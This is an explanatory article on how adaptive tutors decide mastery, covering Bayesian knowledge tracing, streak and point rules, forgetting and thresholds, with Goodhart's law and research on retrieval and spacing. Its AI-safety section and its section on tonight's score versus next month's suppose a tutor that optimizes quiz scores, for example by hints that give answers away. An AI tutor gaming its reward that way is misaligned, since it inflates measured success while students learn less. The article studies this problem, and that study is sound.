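# Adaptive Tutors: Quiz Scores and Durable Understanding

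## What adaptive tutors measure and what they are for

An adaptive tutor is a computer program that chooses problems, hints or reviews for a student based on the student's earlier answers. It keeps a running estimate of what the student can do and usually moves on once the answers are good enough. For example, a twelve-year-old learning to add fractions works out 1/2 + 1/3, then 1/4 + 2/3, then 2/5 + 1/2. She gets all three right, so the program marks the skill as mastered and goes on to the next topic. A month later, a worksheet asks for 3/4 + 1/6. She adds the numerators, adds the denominators and writes 4/10, which is less than 3/4.

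The program worked as designed, since its rule required three correct answers in a row and she gave them. But her teacher wanted her to be able to add fractions next month and next year, and the program had no data on that. Researchers have studied for decades whether higher scores during practice lead to the knowledge people want from a tutor, using laboratory studies, classroom studies and the programs' own logs.

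### Inside a session

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) describes tutors as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task, a problem that takes from a few minutes to an hour, and mainly selects the next task. The inner loop runs once per step, which is an action on the screen that advances the solution, such as typing a line of algebra. Clicking "Help" does not count as a step, even when the help enables the student to solve the problem.

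The steps for 1/2 + 1/3 might be to enter 6 as the common denominator, then 3/6 and 2/6, then 5/6. Programs differ in how much they intervene. Andes, a physics tutor, colours each step green or red at once and gives a hint only on request. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor does the same but also offers a hint after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer.

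An adaptive tutor keeps a record for each skill. Researchers call such a skill a "knowledge component", which Koedinger and Aleven, in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, describe as roughly the knowledge that a single step requires. In the Cognitive Tutors, an on-screen "skill meter" shows the current estimates. The program chooses problems that exercise the skills that need more practice, and it continues until every skill in the unit passes a mastery rule, the tutor's test for counting a skill as learned. Some tutors base this rule on a count of correct answers, and others use a statistical estimate of whether the student knows the skill.

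Hints usually come in a sequence, and the last one gives the answer. A student who clicks through to it completes the step without working it out. Koedinger and Aleven point out that the mastery algorithm then brings the same skill back in a later problem, where the student has to show it unaided. Tutor designers have long distinguished answers given with help from answers given without it. But the later problem does not test whether the student still has the skill after a month.

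### From Bloom's classroom to language models

The idea behind adaptive tutors predates the software. In 1968 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom proposed "learning for mastery", in which students take a test at the end of each unit, and those who fail get extra teaching and retake it before moving on. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a review of research on tutoring and mastery learning, describes tests given weekly or monthly, and a rival scheme, Keller's Personalized System of Instruction, in which students advanced at their own pace. A computer could assess students after every answer and also let each one move at their own pace.

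The Cognitive Tutors came out of a psychology laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Work began in 1983 on one tutor for the programming language LISP and another for geometry proofs. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Tutors*, recall that they mainly wanted to learn how people acquire skills, and that practical classroom results came second. Their theory held that a skill consists largely of small if-then rules. One rule is roughly that if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, then the student should set out to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. Each tutor contained enough rules to solve every problem by itself. It compared the student's work with the solution paths that the rules allowed, almost symbol by symbol in the LISP tutor.

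Later versions became part of whole mathematics courses. According to Koedinger and Aleven, students in those courses spend about 40 percent of their time using the software and the rest in teacher-led activities. A school that tries out such a course is therefore testing the teacher-led activities as well as the software.

ALEKS, which researchers at the University of California, Irvine, developed in the 1990s, first estimates which topics in a course the student already knows, then offers topics whose prerequisites the student has met. ASSISTments, which Neil and Cristina Heffernan started at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the early 2000s, gives teachers free online problem sets with hints and immediate feedback, and lets researchers run experiments inside them. Khan Academy grew from Salman Khan's video lessons into what Nintil calls the best-known large-scale use of mastery learning.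 The newest tutors use large language models to converse with students. They can answer a vague question in the student's own terms, but they can also give the complete solution unless their designers prevent it. A general chatbot that a student uses for homework applies no mastery rule.

### Practice performance and durable understanding

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning well before adaptive tutors existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or immediately after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support later use. They write that teaching should aim for knowledge that is "both durable and flexible", meaning that students can still access it after a period of disuse and in settings unlike the lesson.

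Practice performance is how well a student answers during practice or right after it, often with help available. Durable understanding is knowledge the student can still use after a delay, without help, on unfamiliar problems. A retention test checks whether the student can still use earlier material after days, weeks or months. Transfer means using that knowledge on problems that differ from those in practice. A student can have good retention and poor transfer if, for example, she still adds fractions perfectly months later but doesn't recognize when a recipe requires adding them.

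Between practice performance and durable understanding lie three gaps, of time, help and test.

The most obvious gap is time. A tutor last measures a skill minutes after practice, but the student needs it weeks later. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on human performance that deals largely with training adults, warned that someone who meets a high standard at the end of training may fail months later. It also mentions a study of US Army recruits learning a procedure, where the standard was three trials in a row without error, much like the rule in the fractions example. The Council called the way trainers choose such thresholds "quite arbitrary".

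Help is easier to overlook because it includes more than hints. If the student enters 5 as the common denominator and the box turns red, she fixes it before adding the fractions. Her final answer is right, and she never asked for help. On paper, the same slip would have made her answer wrong. A language model can supply the entire answer. The help gap is the difference between how a student performs with all this help and how she performs once it is removed.

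The test gap concerns who wrote the questions. A tutor's own quiz tends to resemble the tutor's own problems. The Pittsburgh Science of Learning Center (PSLC), a research centre that has run many classroom studies with tutors, calls the usual kind of test a "normal post-test". PSLC's *Normal post-test* defines it as a test that immediately follows instruction and has problems of the same form with different content. Such a test measures neither long-term retention nor transfer. For "robust" learning, PSLC's *Root node* requires long-term retention, transfer to distant problems, and faster learning of whatever comes next. An examination written by people who never saw the tutor may set a fractions problem between one on decimals and one on areas, so the student has to recognise what kind of problem it is, whereas in the tutor the unit's title told her.

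In practice, a delay, a different task and different conditions tend to come together. The National Research Council gives the example of a technician who has learned to repair a pump in a nuclear power plant. The first real repair may come months later, on a somewhat different pump, in heat that the training never included. The Council treats retention as a special case of transfer, because no later occasion exactly reproduces the conditions of training. When several things change at once, a drop in scores is hard to interpret. The student with the worksheet had waited a month, had no coloured boxes and faced a page that someone else had written. To find out which of these mattered, an experimenter has to vary them separately, for instance by giving one group of students the same type of problem without hints on the same day, and another group a month later.

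### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of their real goal. Adaptive tutors use practice performance as a proxy for durable understanding, which is sensible because students who understand fractions answer more fraction problems correctly.

A tutor works from a proxy because it cannot measure durable understanding while it teaches. One reason is that nobody can observe learning directly. VanLehn separates "learning events", which happen in the student's head, from steps, which the computer can record. A student who types 5/6 may understand common denominators or may be copying the pattern of the previous problem, and the record looks the same. The other reason is that the tutor has to pick the next problem before anyone can measure what she will know next month. A program can test her again in a month, but the result comes too late for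 that choice, and the test slightly changes the knowledge it measures, since recalling an answer is itself practice. Often the later result goes to somebody else. The National Research Council observed this in the military, where the people who train a recruit are frequently not the people who see the recruit work.

The difficulty with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

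El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put the idea into a small equation:

M = G + ξ

For a tutor, the measure M would be the practice score, the goal G would be durable understanding, and the discrepancy ξ (xi) between them would be everything else that moves the score, such as hints, easy problems, luck, or an answer still fresh from two minutes ago. As long as nobody selects for M, a high M mostly indicates a high G. But if a company compares fifty versions of its tutor and keeps the one with the best practice scores, it selects partly for a high G and partly for a high ξ.

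El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation between the measure M and the goal G changes among the top scorers as selection gets stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful. The outcome depends on how often the discrepancy ξ takes extreme values. When it often does, their rule of thumb is that selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive, even if measure and goal correlate at 0.9 overall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews such results and adds a benign case, in which extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy and optimizing the measure keeps helping. The proofs it reviews cover particular families of distributions, while *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out definitions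 that do not require goal and discrepancy to be independent.

This mathematics may apply only partly to tutors, because the most alarming theorems need a discrepancy that can grow without limit, and a quiz score stops at 100 percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more usable list, from Manheim and Garrabrant, of four ways a proxy can fail. The correlation may be imperfect, so that some high scorers were lucky (a student who gets six problems in ten right will get the first three right about one time in five). The relation may hold for ordinary scores but break at extreme ones. Somebody may game the measure, as a student does by clicking straight through to the last hint. Or an action may raise the proxy without affecting the goal. This last kind, which the list calls causal, seems closest to the worry about tutors, since one more hint makes a correct answer more likely today but may not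 improve what the student understands next month.

### Randomized experiments and effect sizes

To learn whether a change to a tutor helps, researchers prefer a randomized experiment, in which chance decides who gets the change. Software companies call this an A/B test when they run it inside a live product. Suppose a random draw assigns 100 students to a version that requires three correct answers in a row and 100 to a version that requires five. A month later, 54 students in the three-answer group solve a new problem, compared with 62 in the five-answer group. If the students had chosen for themselves, the more motivated ones might have picked the longer version and done better anyway. The draw makes the groups alike on average, even in things nobody recorded, such as help at home, so the difference of 8 percentage points comes from either the rule or chance. Chance alone often produces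 a gap that large between groups of 100 but hardly ever between groups of 2,000, which is one attraction of running experiments inside a large platform.

Different studies use different tests, so researchers convert differences in average scores into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If one group averages 64 on a test, the other averages 60 and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2 SD. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, a gain of 20 points is also 0.2 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

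A common convention in the social sciences labels an effect of 0.2 SD small. Nintil places it at the boundary between medium and large for education, because students gain only about 0.26 SD in reading between fifth and sixth grade, and the average effect across 141 large trials of educational programmes was 0.06 SD. Converting results to standard deviations also does not remove the differences between tests. A gain of 0.2 SD on the tutor's own quiz an hour later is a very different achievement from the same gain on a state examination in June.

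### Why the case matters for AI safety

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a training objective is at best a proxy for what an AI system's designers want. Adaptive tutors are a small instance of this problem, but they also act on the person whose answers are used to measure them. A hint changes both the student and the student's record. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worry about this arrangement in recommendation systems. They simulated a user whose preferences shift in response to an algorithm's recommendations and found that a strong Goodhart's law could appear even in that very simple setting. They argue that tests on a fixed dataset cannot detect it. The same objection applies to judging a new tutor by replaying old students' answers, since those students never used the new tutor.

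Someone can test whether an adaptive tutor's lessons lasted by giving the student 3/4 + 1/6 on paper a month later and seeing whether she writes 11/12. Few systems that optimize a proxy by influencing a person's mind make it so easy to check the real goal. With a recommendation system, for example, it is hard to say what test would show whether a year of videos did the viewer good.

The pressure to raise the proxy score varies a good deal between tutors. A rule that requires three correct answers in a row adds little, because it sets a threshold without searching for ways to raise the score. More pressure comes from a company that keeps whichever version wins its A/B tests on practice scores, and from students who look for the quickest way through a unit. The most would come from training a tutor by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries many actions and shifts towards those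 that earn the largest reward, the number it is designed to maximize. If that reward depends only on whether the student gets the next question right, the most effective hint may be one that gives the answer away.

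## How a tutor decides that a student has mastered a skill

Tutors generally decide mastery the way *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* describes, by reducing a student's answers to one number and ending practice when that number reaches a threshold. In the Cognitive Tutors, the number is the probability that the student knows the skill, which the tutor estimates using Bayesian knowledge tracing.

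### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe the method as they used it to teach LISP. For each skill a student is in one of two states, learned or unlearned. The tutor has only the answers to go by, and it interprets them with four probabilities for each skill:

- the prior, *p*: the student already knows the skill before the first question, perhaps from reading
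- learning, *t*: a student who does not know the skill picks it up at any one question
- slip, *s*: a student who knows the skill answers wrongly
- guess, *g*: a student who does not know the skill answers correctly

The tutor keeps an estimate *k* that the student knows the skill. It starts at *p*, and each answer changes it in two stages. Bayes' rule first revises the estimate in light of the answer:

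after a correct answer: k′ = k(1 − s) / [k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g]

after a wrong answer: k′ = ks / [ks + (1 − k)(1 − g)]

Then the tutor allows for the chance that the student learned something from the question:

new k = k′ + (1 − k′)t

Suppose the prior is 0.3, learning is 0.2, slip is 0.1 and guess is 0.2, and the student with the fractions gets her first problem right. Either she knew the skill and didn't slip (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or she didn't know it and guessed correctly (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The probability that she knew it, k′, is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. Adding a fifth of the remaining 0.34 for learning raises the estimate to 0.73. A second correct answer raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.99. The usual threshold is 0.95, so the tutor marks the skill as mastered after the third answer.

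A wrong first answer would have lowered the estimate only from 0.3 to 0.24. Van de Sande (2013) shows in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* that unbroken correct answers push the estimate towards 1, while unbroken errors push it towards a floor above zero, because the tutor adds the learning term even after an error. With these settings the floor is about 0.23, and three correct answers from there raise the estimate to 0.66, 0.92 and then 0.98. Three correct answers in a row are therefore always enough for mastery with these settings, even after a long run of errors.

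Designers usually estimate the four probabilities from earlier students' answers, but more than one set of values may fit those answers. Van de Sande shows that if a designer fits the model to class averages, many combinations of prior and guess produce the same learning curve. In the fractions example, one such combination is a prior of zero and a guess probability of 0.41. With those values, the same three correct answers yield an estimate of 0.74, so the student keeps practising. Fitting the model to each student's sequence of answers removes this particular ambiguity. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of plausible values for each probability, whereas most existing software reports only a single best estimate.

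### What happens while the student is away

None of these formulas has a term for elapsed time. Corbett and Anderson explicitly assume that a skill can go from unlearned to learned but never back. If the tutor's estimate for the student reaches 0.99 in June and she does no mathematics all summer, the estimate is still 0.99 in September.

The estimated probability that the student knows the skill would fall if the tutor tested her again and she answered incorrectly. Three errors in a row would lower it to 0.93, then 0.70, then 0.38. But the model allows only two explanations for these errors, that she slipped or that she never knew the skill. There is also little reason for the tutor to test her again once it has marked the skill as mastered.

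The usual repair is a forgetting probability *f*, the chance that a student who knows the skill loses it before the next question. Pradhan and colleagues write the second stage as

new k = k′(1 − f) + (1 − k′)t

and standard knowledge tracing is the case where f is zero. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one chance to forget. *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) counts questions on other skills that come in between, which suits a busy hour of mixed practice. A summer with no questions at all would then cause no more forgetting than a pause of ten seconds. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes a version with one forgetting rate for the same day and another for a new day, and a further version in which knowledge decays exponentially with time. If the fractions student had a 2 percent chance of losing the skill each day, her 0.99 would drop to 0.54 in thirty days.

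Some recent systems are designed to account for elapsed time. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025) presents a language-model tutor that multiplies its mastery estimate by a factor that decays exponentially over time. *PACE* (2026), a training system for emergency call-takers, uses a power law instead, so its estimate of a skill falls quickly at first and more slowly later, at a rate fitted to each trainee.

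Adding a forgetting term does not guarantee good predictions. *FRAC-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (Kadir, 2026) compared several models on 676,848 answers from 1,694 ASSISTments students. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. After gaps of two weeks or more, Kadir's version of standard knowledge tracing scored 0.53, and a version that accounted for elapsed time scored 0.52. The standard model also scored only 0.53 on all answers together, so the long gaps don't fully explain its weak predictions. A neural network did better after long gaps, at 0.63, but that is still a weak forecast. Kadir also designed a new memory term based on a student's past changes in mastery, but the model predicted answers after long gaps slightly better without it.

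The data are part of the problem. Students return to a skill when the curriculum or their teacher sends them back, so the gap between practice sessions doesn't vary independently of everything else. According to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026), researchers usually choose forgetting terms to improve a model's fit and then inspect the fitted rates by eye, without testing whether the true rates could be recovered from the data.

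### Streaks and points

A streak rule is much easier to explain to a twelve-year-old. She has to get three answers right in a row, and an error resets her count to zero. *Mastery Learning Heuristics and Their Hidden Models* (Doroudi, 2020) reports that ASSISTments uses such a rule in its Skill Builder exercises. It also reports that Khan Academy formerly used one for mastery and still required a run of correct answers to reach its "Proficient" level.

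The rule has a weakness that anyone can work out with a coin. Suppose a student is right half the time and learns nothing from practice. Let E be the average number of questions he still needs when he has no streak, E₁ the number when he has one correct answer behind him, and E₂ the number when he has two. Each question costs one, and then he either moves up or starts again:

E₂ = 1 + ½E

E₁ = 1 + ½E₂ + ½E

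E = 1 + ½E₁ + ½E

The solution is E = 14. Half of such students get their three in a row within the first ten questions. For a student who answers correctly with probability q, the average wait for N in a row is (1/qᴺ − 1)/(1 − q), which gives these figures:

| Chance of a correct answer | Questions needed for three in a row | Questions needed for five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 6.9 |
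| 80% | 4.8 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 14 | 62 |
| 20% | 155 | 3,905 |

A student who is right one time in five will presumably give up, or a teacher will step in, long before question 155. A student who is right half the time is more of a concern, because he could pass after fourteen questions, which is an ordinary evening's homework. Requiring five correct answers in a row would hold him back for much longer, and would add about three questions for a student who is right 90 percent of the time.

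Doroudi proves that streak rules, though they look cruder than Bayesian knowledge tracing, are a special case of it in which slips never happen. If the slip probability in the fractions example is set to zero and the other three values are kept, any error proves that the student lacks the skill. The estimate falls to zero, and the learning term then raises it to 0.2. The next three correct answers raise it to 0.64, 0.92 and 0.99. A student who starts at the prior of 0.3 also needs three correct answers, because two raise the estimate only to 0.949, just below the threshold of 0.95. These settings therefore give exactly the three-in-a-row rule. When slips are possible, an error is weaker evidence that the student lacks the skill. Under the original settings, the estimate is 0.72 after two correct answers and one wrong one, and two more correct answers are enough to reach the threshold.

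*Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, 2025) describes how ALEKS scores a student's mastery of a topic. The score starts at 0. A correct answer adds 1 point, or 2 if it immediately follows another correct answer. An error subtracts 1, but the score never goes below 0, and a second wrong try at the same question doesn't lower it further. Opening the worked explanation doesn't change the score, but the next correct answer then earns only 1 point. To master a topic, the student needs 5 points if an initial assessment classified it as unknown to her, or 3 if the assessment was uncertain. Five errors in a row count as a failed attempt, and the program suggests another topic.

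Two correct answers in a row therefore earn 3 points and three earn 5, so a 3-point threshold is no stricter than requiring two correct answers in a row, and a 5-point threshold is no stricter than requiring three. If the student who is right half the time opens the explanation after every error, he needs an average of 6 questions to reach 3 points and about 12 to reach 5, ignoring the stop after five errors. Matayoshi and colleagues say that the rules evolved through experience, with the aim of getting students through as much material as possible without harming retention. Researchers at ALEKS did not begin to study the two thresholds in isolation until 2022, and they later compared them in a randomized experiment.

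Doroudi also found that simpler point rules of this kind resemble the statistical methods factories use to detect a change in a machine's defect rate, except that here the change is a sudden rise in correct answers. Such a method makes no assumption about how people learn, so it cannot give the probability that a particular student knows the skill. But the designer can control the false alarm rate, for instance by setting the points so that 95 percent of students who have learned nothing would have to answer at least a chosen number of questions before the tutor passed them by mistake.

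### Where to put the threshold

Bayesian knowledge tracing is more than thirty years old, and newer models predict students' next answers better. Tutors still use it, partly because teachers can understand its estimates. One such tutor is Rori, which teaches mathematics over WhatsApp in seven African countries and lets students move on whatever their estimate. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) used Rori's logs to test whether an estimate of 0.95 is high enough to count as mastery. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate between 0.95 and 0.98 answered 69 percent of the next lesson's questions correctly, compared with 83 percent for those at 0.98 or above.

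Zhang and colleagues conclude that the higher threshold brings additional benefits. But the 14-point gap shrank to about 4 points once their analysis accounted for differences between students and between problems, so most of the gap probably reflects which students reach 0.98. They measured performance in the next lesson, which may come minutes later.

The same threshold can also be lenient in one model and severe in another. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied thresholds from 0.50 to 0.99 to six models and four public datasets. On the ASSISTments data, a threshold of 0.80 would have let students advance in 88.9 percent of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing and in 11.3 percent under Deep Knowledge Tracing, a neural network trained to predict the next answer. The Bayesian model estimates the probability that a student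 knows the skill. The network estimates the probability that she will answer correctly, which tends to be lower because she may slip. In the fractions example, the chance of a correct answer can never exceed 0.90, even if she knows the skill, so a company that replaced the Bayesian model with the network and kept its 0.95 threshold would never let her move on.

Under Bayesian knowledge tracing, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed how students performed after advancing by no more than 0.005 on any dataset. This may be because the estimate climbs in large jumps. In the worked example, it goes from 0.73 to 0.94 to 0.99, so thresholds of 0.95 and 0.98 both require three correct answers.

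With the neural networks, higher thresholds usually went with better performance afterwards. But Meng and colleagues point out that a strict threshold selects stronger students, whose later answers would have been better anyway, and the same applies to Rori. In some settings, the students with the best earlier records advanced more than three times as often as those with the weakest. In an earlier analysis, *Analysis and design of mastery learning criteria*, Pelánek and Řihák (2018) concluded that the threshold and the kind of data behind it matter more than the choice of model. That fits these results, provided the threshold is set separately for each model.

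### How a mastery score can go wrong

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of proxy failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A mastery rule can fail in any of these ways.

In the regressional kind, some students pass by luck. Suppose 50 of 100 students know the skill and answer correctly 90 percent of the time, while the other 50 are right half the time and learn nothing as they practice. If everyone gets three questions, about 36 of the first group and 6 of the second get all three right. Roughly one pass in seven is a mistake, which a school might accept. But under a mastery rule, the tutor keeps asking questions until the student passes, and with enough questions all 100 do. Passing then doesn't help distinguish the two groups, but the number of questions a student needed does.

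Corbett and Anderson's tutor kept setting extra exercises until its estimate that the student knew each programming rule reached 0.95. Students who needed more exercises tended to score lower on the quiz, with a correlation of −0.52. If the estimates had been right, these students should have ended up knowing as much as those who needed fewer. After Corbett and Anderson revised the model and tried it with 25 students, the correlation was still −0.44. The final estimates, all between 0.95 and 1, did not reliably predict the quiz results.

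Luck is one possible reason, but the tutor also used the same four probabilities for every student, so it would have overrated slow learners and let them move on too early. Corbett and Anderson also point out that the quiz took place in a different programming environment, and that students may have prepared for it differently. Finally, they suggest that some students had learned a rule that gave correct answers in early exercises but failed in later sections. The early exercises used simple lists, which a student could handle with an everyday idea of a list, without understanding how LISP nests one list inside another.

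Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal kind with wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Quizzes have a similar ceiling. Among students who score between 40 and 80 percent, a higher score is decent evidence of better understanding. If a company adjusts its tutor until nearly everyone scores 95 percent, perhaps by making each problem a close copy of the one before, the remaining differences in score may be very weak evidence of who will remember fractions in a month.

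In the causal kind, somebody raises the score without increasing learning. Suppose the company prints a clue above each answer box, and students who lack the skill now get 60 percent right instead of 20. The tutor still uses a guess probability of 0.2, so after three correct answers it puts the probability of mastery at 0.99. With the true guess probability, the estimate would be 0.82 and the student would go on practising. Refitting the model to new data would fix this, but only if someone noticed the problem. The rules that Doroudi analyses count only the first attempt at each question, so students can't raise their scores by trying again. But correct answers that depend on smaller aids, such as easier numbers or a unit title that gives away the method, still count as the student's own work.

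Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals, such as a student who wants to finish his homework. Manheim and Garrabrant compare incentives of this sort to the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. According to the streak table, a student who raises his chance of a correct answer from 20 to 50 percent by copying the pattern of the previous solution cuts the expected number of questions needed to complete a streak from 155 to 14. Under the ALEKS rule, a student could open the explanation before every question, substitute the new numbers into the worked solution, and earn 5 points from five such answers.

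Kadir also warns against optimizing a tutor only for immediate success. Kadir raises this as a concern and does not show that it has done harm, because the ASSISTments data include no language-model help and no randomized delayed tests.

### Tonight's score and next month's

A tutor that maximizes tonight's score can choose the wrong practice because practice time is limited, even when luck, clues and cheating don't affect the score. A small model with invented numbers shows when this happens.

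Suppose a tutor has 20 minutes with a student. In example practice, a worked solution stays on the screen while the student solves similar problems. In retrieval practice, she has to recall the method from memory. Each minute of example practice adds 2 points to tonight's quiz score, and each minute of retrieval practice adds 1. A month later, she keeps 20 percent of what she gained from example practice and 70 percent of what she gained from retrieval practice. Twenty minutes of example practice therefore adds 40 points tonight, of which 8 remain next month, while retrieval practice adds 20, of which 14 remain. A tutor that maximizes tonight's score picks example practice, which leaves the student 6 points lower next month than retrieval practice would have.

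In general, let example practice add *a* points a minute and retrieval practice *b*, and let the student keep a share *u* of the gains from examples and *v* of the gains from retrieval. Examples win tonight if a is greater than b, and they win next month if au is greater than bv. So the two goals conflict whenever

1 < a/b < v/u

Here a/b is 2 and v/u is 3.5. If the student kept 40 percent of the gains from examples, v/u would be 1.75 and the conflict would disappear, because examples would be worth 16 points next month against 14. The goals also agree if both kinds of gain fade at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Fast forgetting makes tonight's score a bad guide only if the gains from the practice that helps most tonight also fade faster.

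Real practice has diminishing returns, and these soften the conflict. Divide the 20 minutes into four blocks of five, let each further block of the same kind add less, and let the student keep 25 percent of the gains from examples and 60 percent of the gains from retrieval:

| Block | Examples, tonight | Examples, next month | Retrieval, tonight | Retrieval, next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 4.0 | 9 | 5.4 |
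| 2nd | 10 | 2.5 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 3rd | 5 | 1.3 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 4th | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 |

Two blocks of examples and two of retrieval give the best score tonight. Replacing one block of examples with a third block of retrieval gives the best score next month, half a point higher than the first plan would. Both plans begin with at least one block of examples, as expected for a student who cannot yet do the problems at all.

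The conflict is sharper when the tutor can save some practice time for next week. Practice next week cannot raise tonight's score, so a tutor that maximizes tonight's score will never save any time, even when the student has almost nothing left to gain tonight. LearnLab's *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment* describes a real case from a geometry tutor. Students' error rate on the area of a rectangle fell only from about 12 percent to 8 percent over 18 rounds of practice. On the area of a trapezoid, it fell from 76 percent to 40 percent over six rounds, which was the most practice any student got. Moving time from rectangles to trapezoids would improve tonight's score and probably next month's too. But LearnLab adds that students need more practice to retain a skill, and that the tutor should spread it out.

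A mastery rule stops the rectangle problems early, which frees some time, but it doesn't determine whether the student should spend that time on a new topic or on reviewing last month's. *DAS3H* (2019), a model in which each skill has its own forgetting curve, starts from this trade-off. Under standard knowledge tracing, review appears to be worth nothing because the estimate for every mastered skill stays at 0.99, even if the student has since forgotten it.

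A company could easily miss such a conflict in its own data. In the first version of the model, switching minutes from retrieval to examples lowers next month's score by 0.3 points for every point it adds tonight. This is the form of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong. But students who practise for 40 minutes will tend to do better both tonight and next month than those who practise for 10, so a chart of all students would show the two scores rising together. To find the conflict, an experimenter has to give everyone the same amount of time and vary how they spend it.

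## Laboratory experiments on practice scores and later memory

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then reread one passage for another seven minutes and spent seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, with no feedback. A third of the students took a final recall test five minutes later, a third after two days and a third after a week.

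| Final test after | Read twice | Read once, recalled once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading was 6 points ahead after five minutes and 14 points behind after two days. A teacher who compared the methods with a quiz at the end of the lesson would have chosen rereading. Each student took the final test at only one of the three delays, so no early test could serve as extra practice for a later one.

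In a second experiment, 180 students each learned one passage. One group read it for four periods, getting through it about 14 times. Another group read it for one period, about three times through, and then tried three times to recall it. The students who only read scored higher after five minutes (83 percent to 71) but lower after a week (40 percent to 61). The groups are harder to compare here because each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period only five. A third group, which read for three periods and recalled once, scored 78 percent after five minutes and 56 percent after a week. The 5-point difference after a week between recalling once and recalling three times could be due to chance, so most of the benefit may come from the first attempt.

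Retrieval practice works best alongside further study. In *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) had students learn word lists and tested them a week later. Students remembered more after repeated testing than after repeated study, but they remembered the most after alternating the two.

### Practising longer or coming back later

To help students remember a skill for longer, a designer could make the tutor set more problems before it moves on. Psychologists call practice beyond the first error-free performance overlearning. *Increasing Retention without Increasing Study Time* (Rohrer and Pashler, 2007) describes an experiment in which students learned ten rare words, such as "cicatrix" for a scar, through flashcard-style self-testing. One group went through the list 5 times and generally had no more than one perfect run. The other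 group went through it 10 times, and most of its members had at least three perfect runs. The second group did much better after one week, but the difference was hardly detectable after four weeks.

Some older results are more favourable. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment by Krueger, in which people who studied a word list for twice as long as it took to learn it recalled more of it up to 28 days later. Rohrer and Pashler note that most experiments on such overlearning tested people within a week, and many within an hour, though Krueger's is an exception. They add that the procedure affects how long the benefit remains detectable.

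Even where overlearning helps, it takes extra time that the student could spend on something else. One alternative is to come back to the same material later. Rohrer and Pashler report two experiments on counting the arrangements of a string of letters with repeats, such as abbccc, which has 60. In the first, students who worked nine practice problems did no better after one or four weeks than students who worked three. In the other, everyone took the test a week after practice ended:

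| Practice | Test score |
|---|---|
| Two problems in one session | 46% |
| Four problems in one session | 49% |
| Four problems split between two sessions a week apart | 74% |

Doubling the number of problems in one session made no reliable difference, while spreading the same four problems over two sessions added 25 points.

A quiz at the end of practice can miss the benefit of spacing. Soderstrom and Bjork describe high school students who learned French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same immediately afterwards, but a week later the students who had spread out their practice recalled more.

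### How long to wait

The best gap between two study sessions depends on how long the student needs to remember the material. Rohrer and Pashler describe an experiment in which students learned Swahili words in two sessions and took a test ten days after the second. The gap between sessions ranged from five minutes to 14 days, and a one-day gap gave the best scores. When other students learned the names of obscure objects and were tested six months later, the best gap was about a month.

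In a 2008 experiment, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues varied both the gap between two study sessions and the delay before a test. Their 1,354 participants learned unfamiliar facts in sessions between 20 minutes and 105 days apart, and took the test 7 to 350 days after the second session. The best gap grew with the delay, but more slowly. A practical rule is to make the gap 5 to 10 percent of the delay. For a test 350 days after the second session, that means a gap of about 18 to 35 days. If the rule also applies to adding fractions, a student who learns to add them on 1 September and needs to do so the following September should return to them between about 19 September and 6 October.

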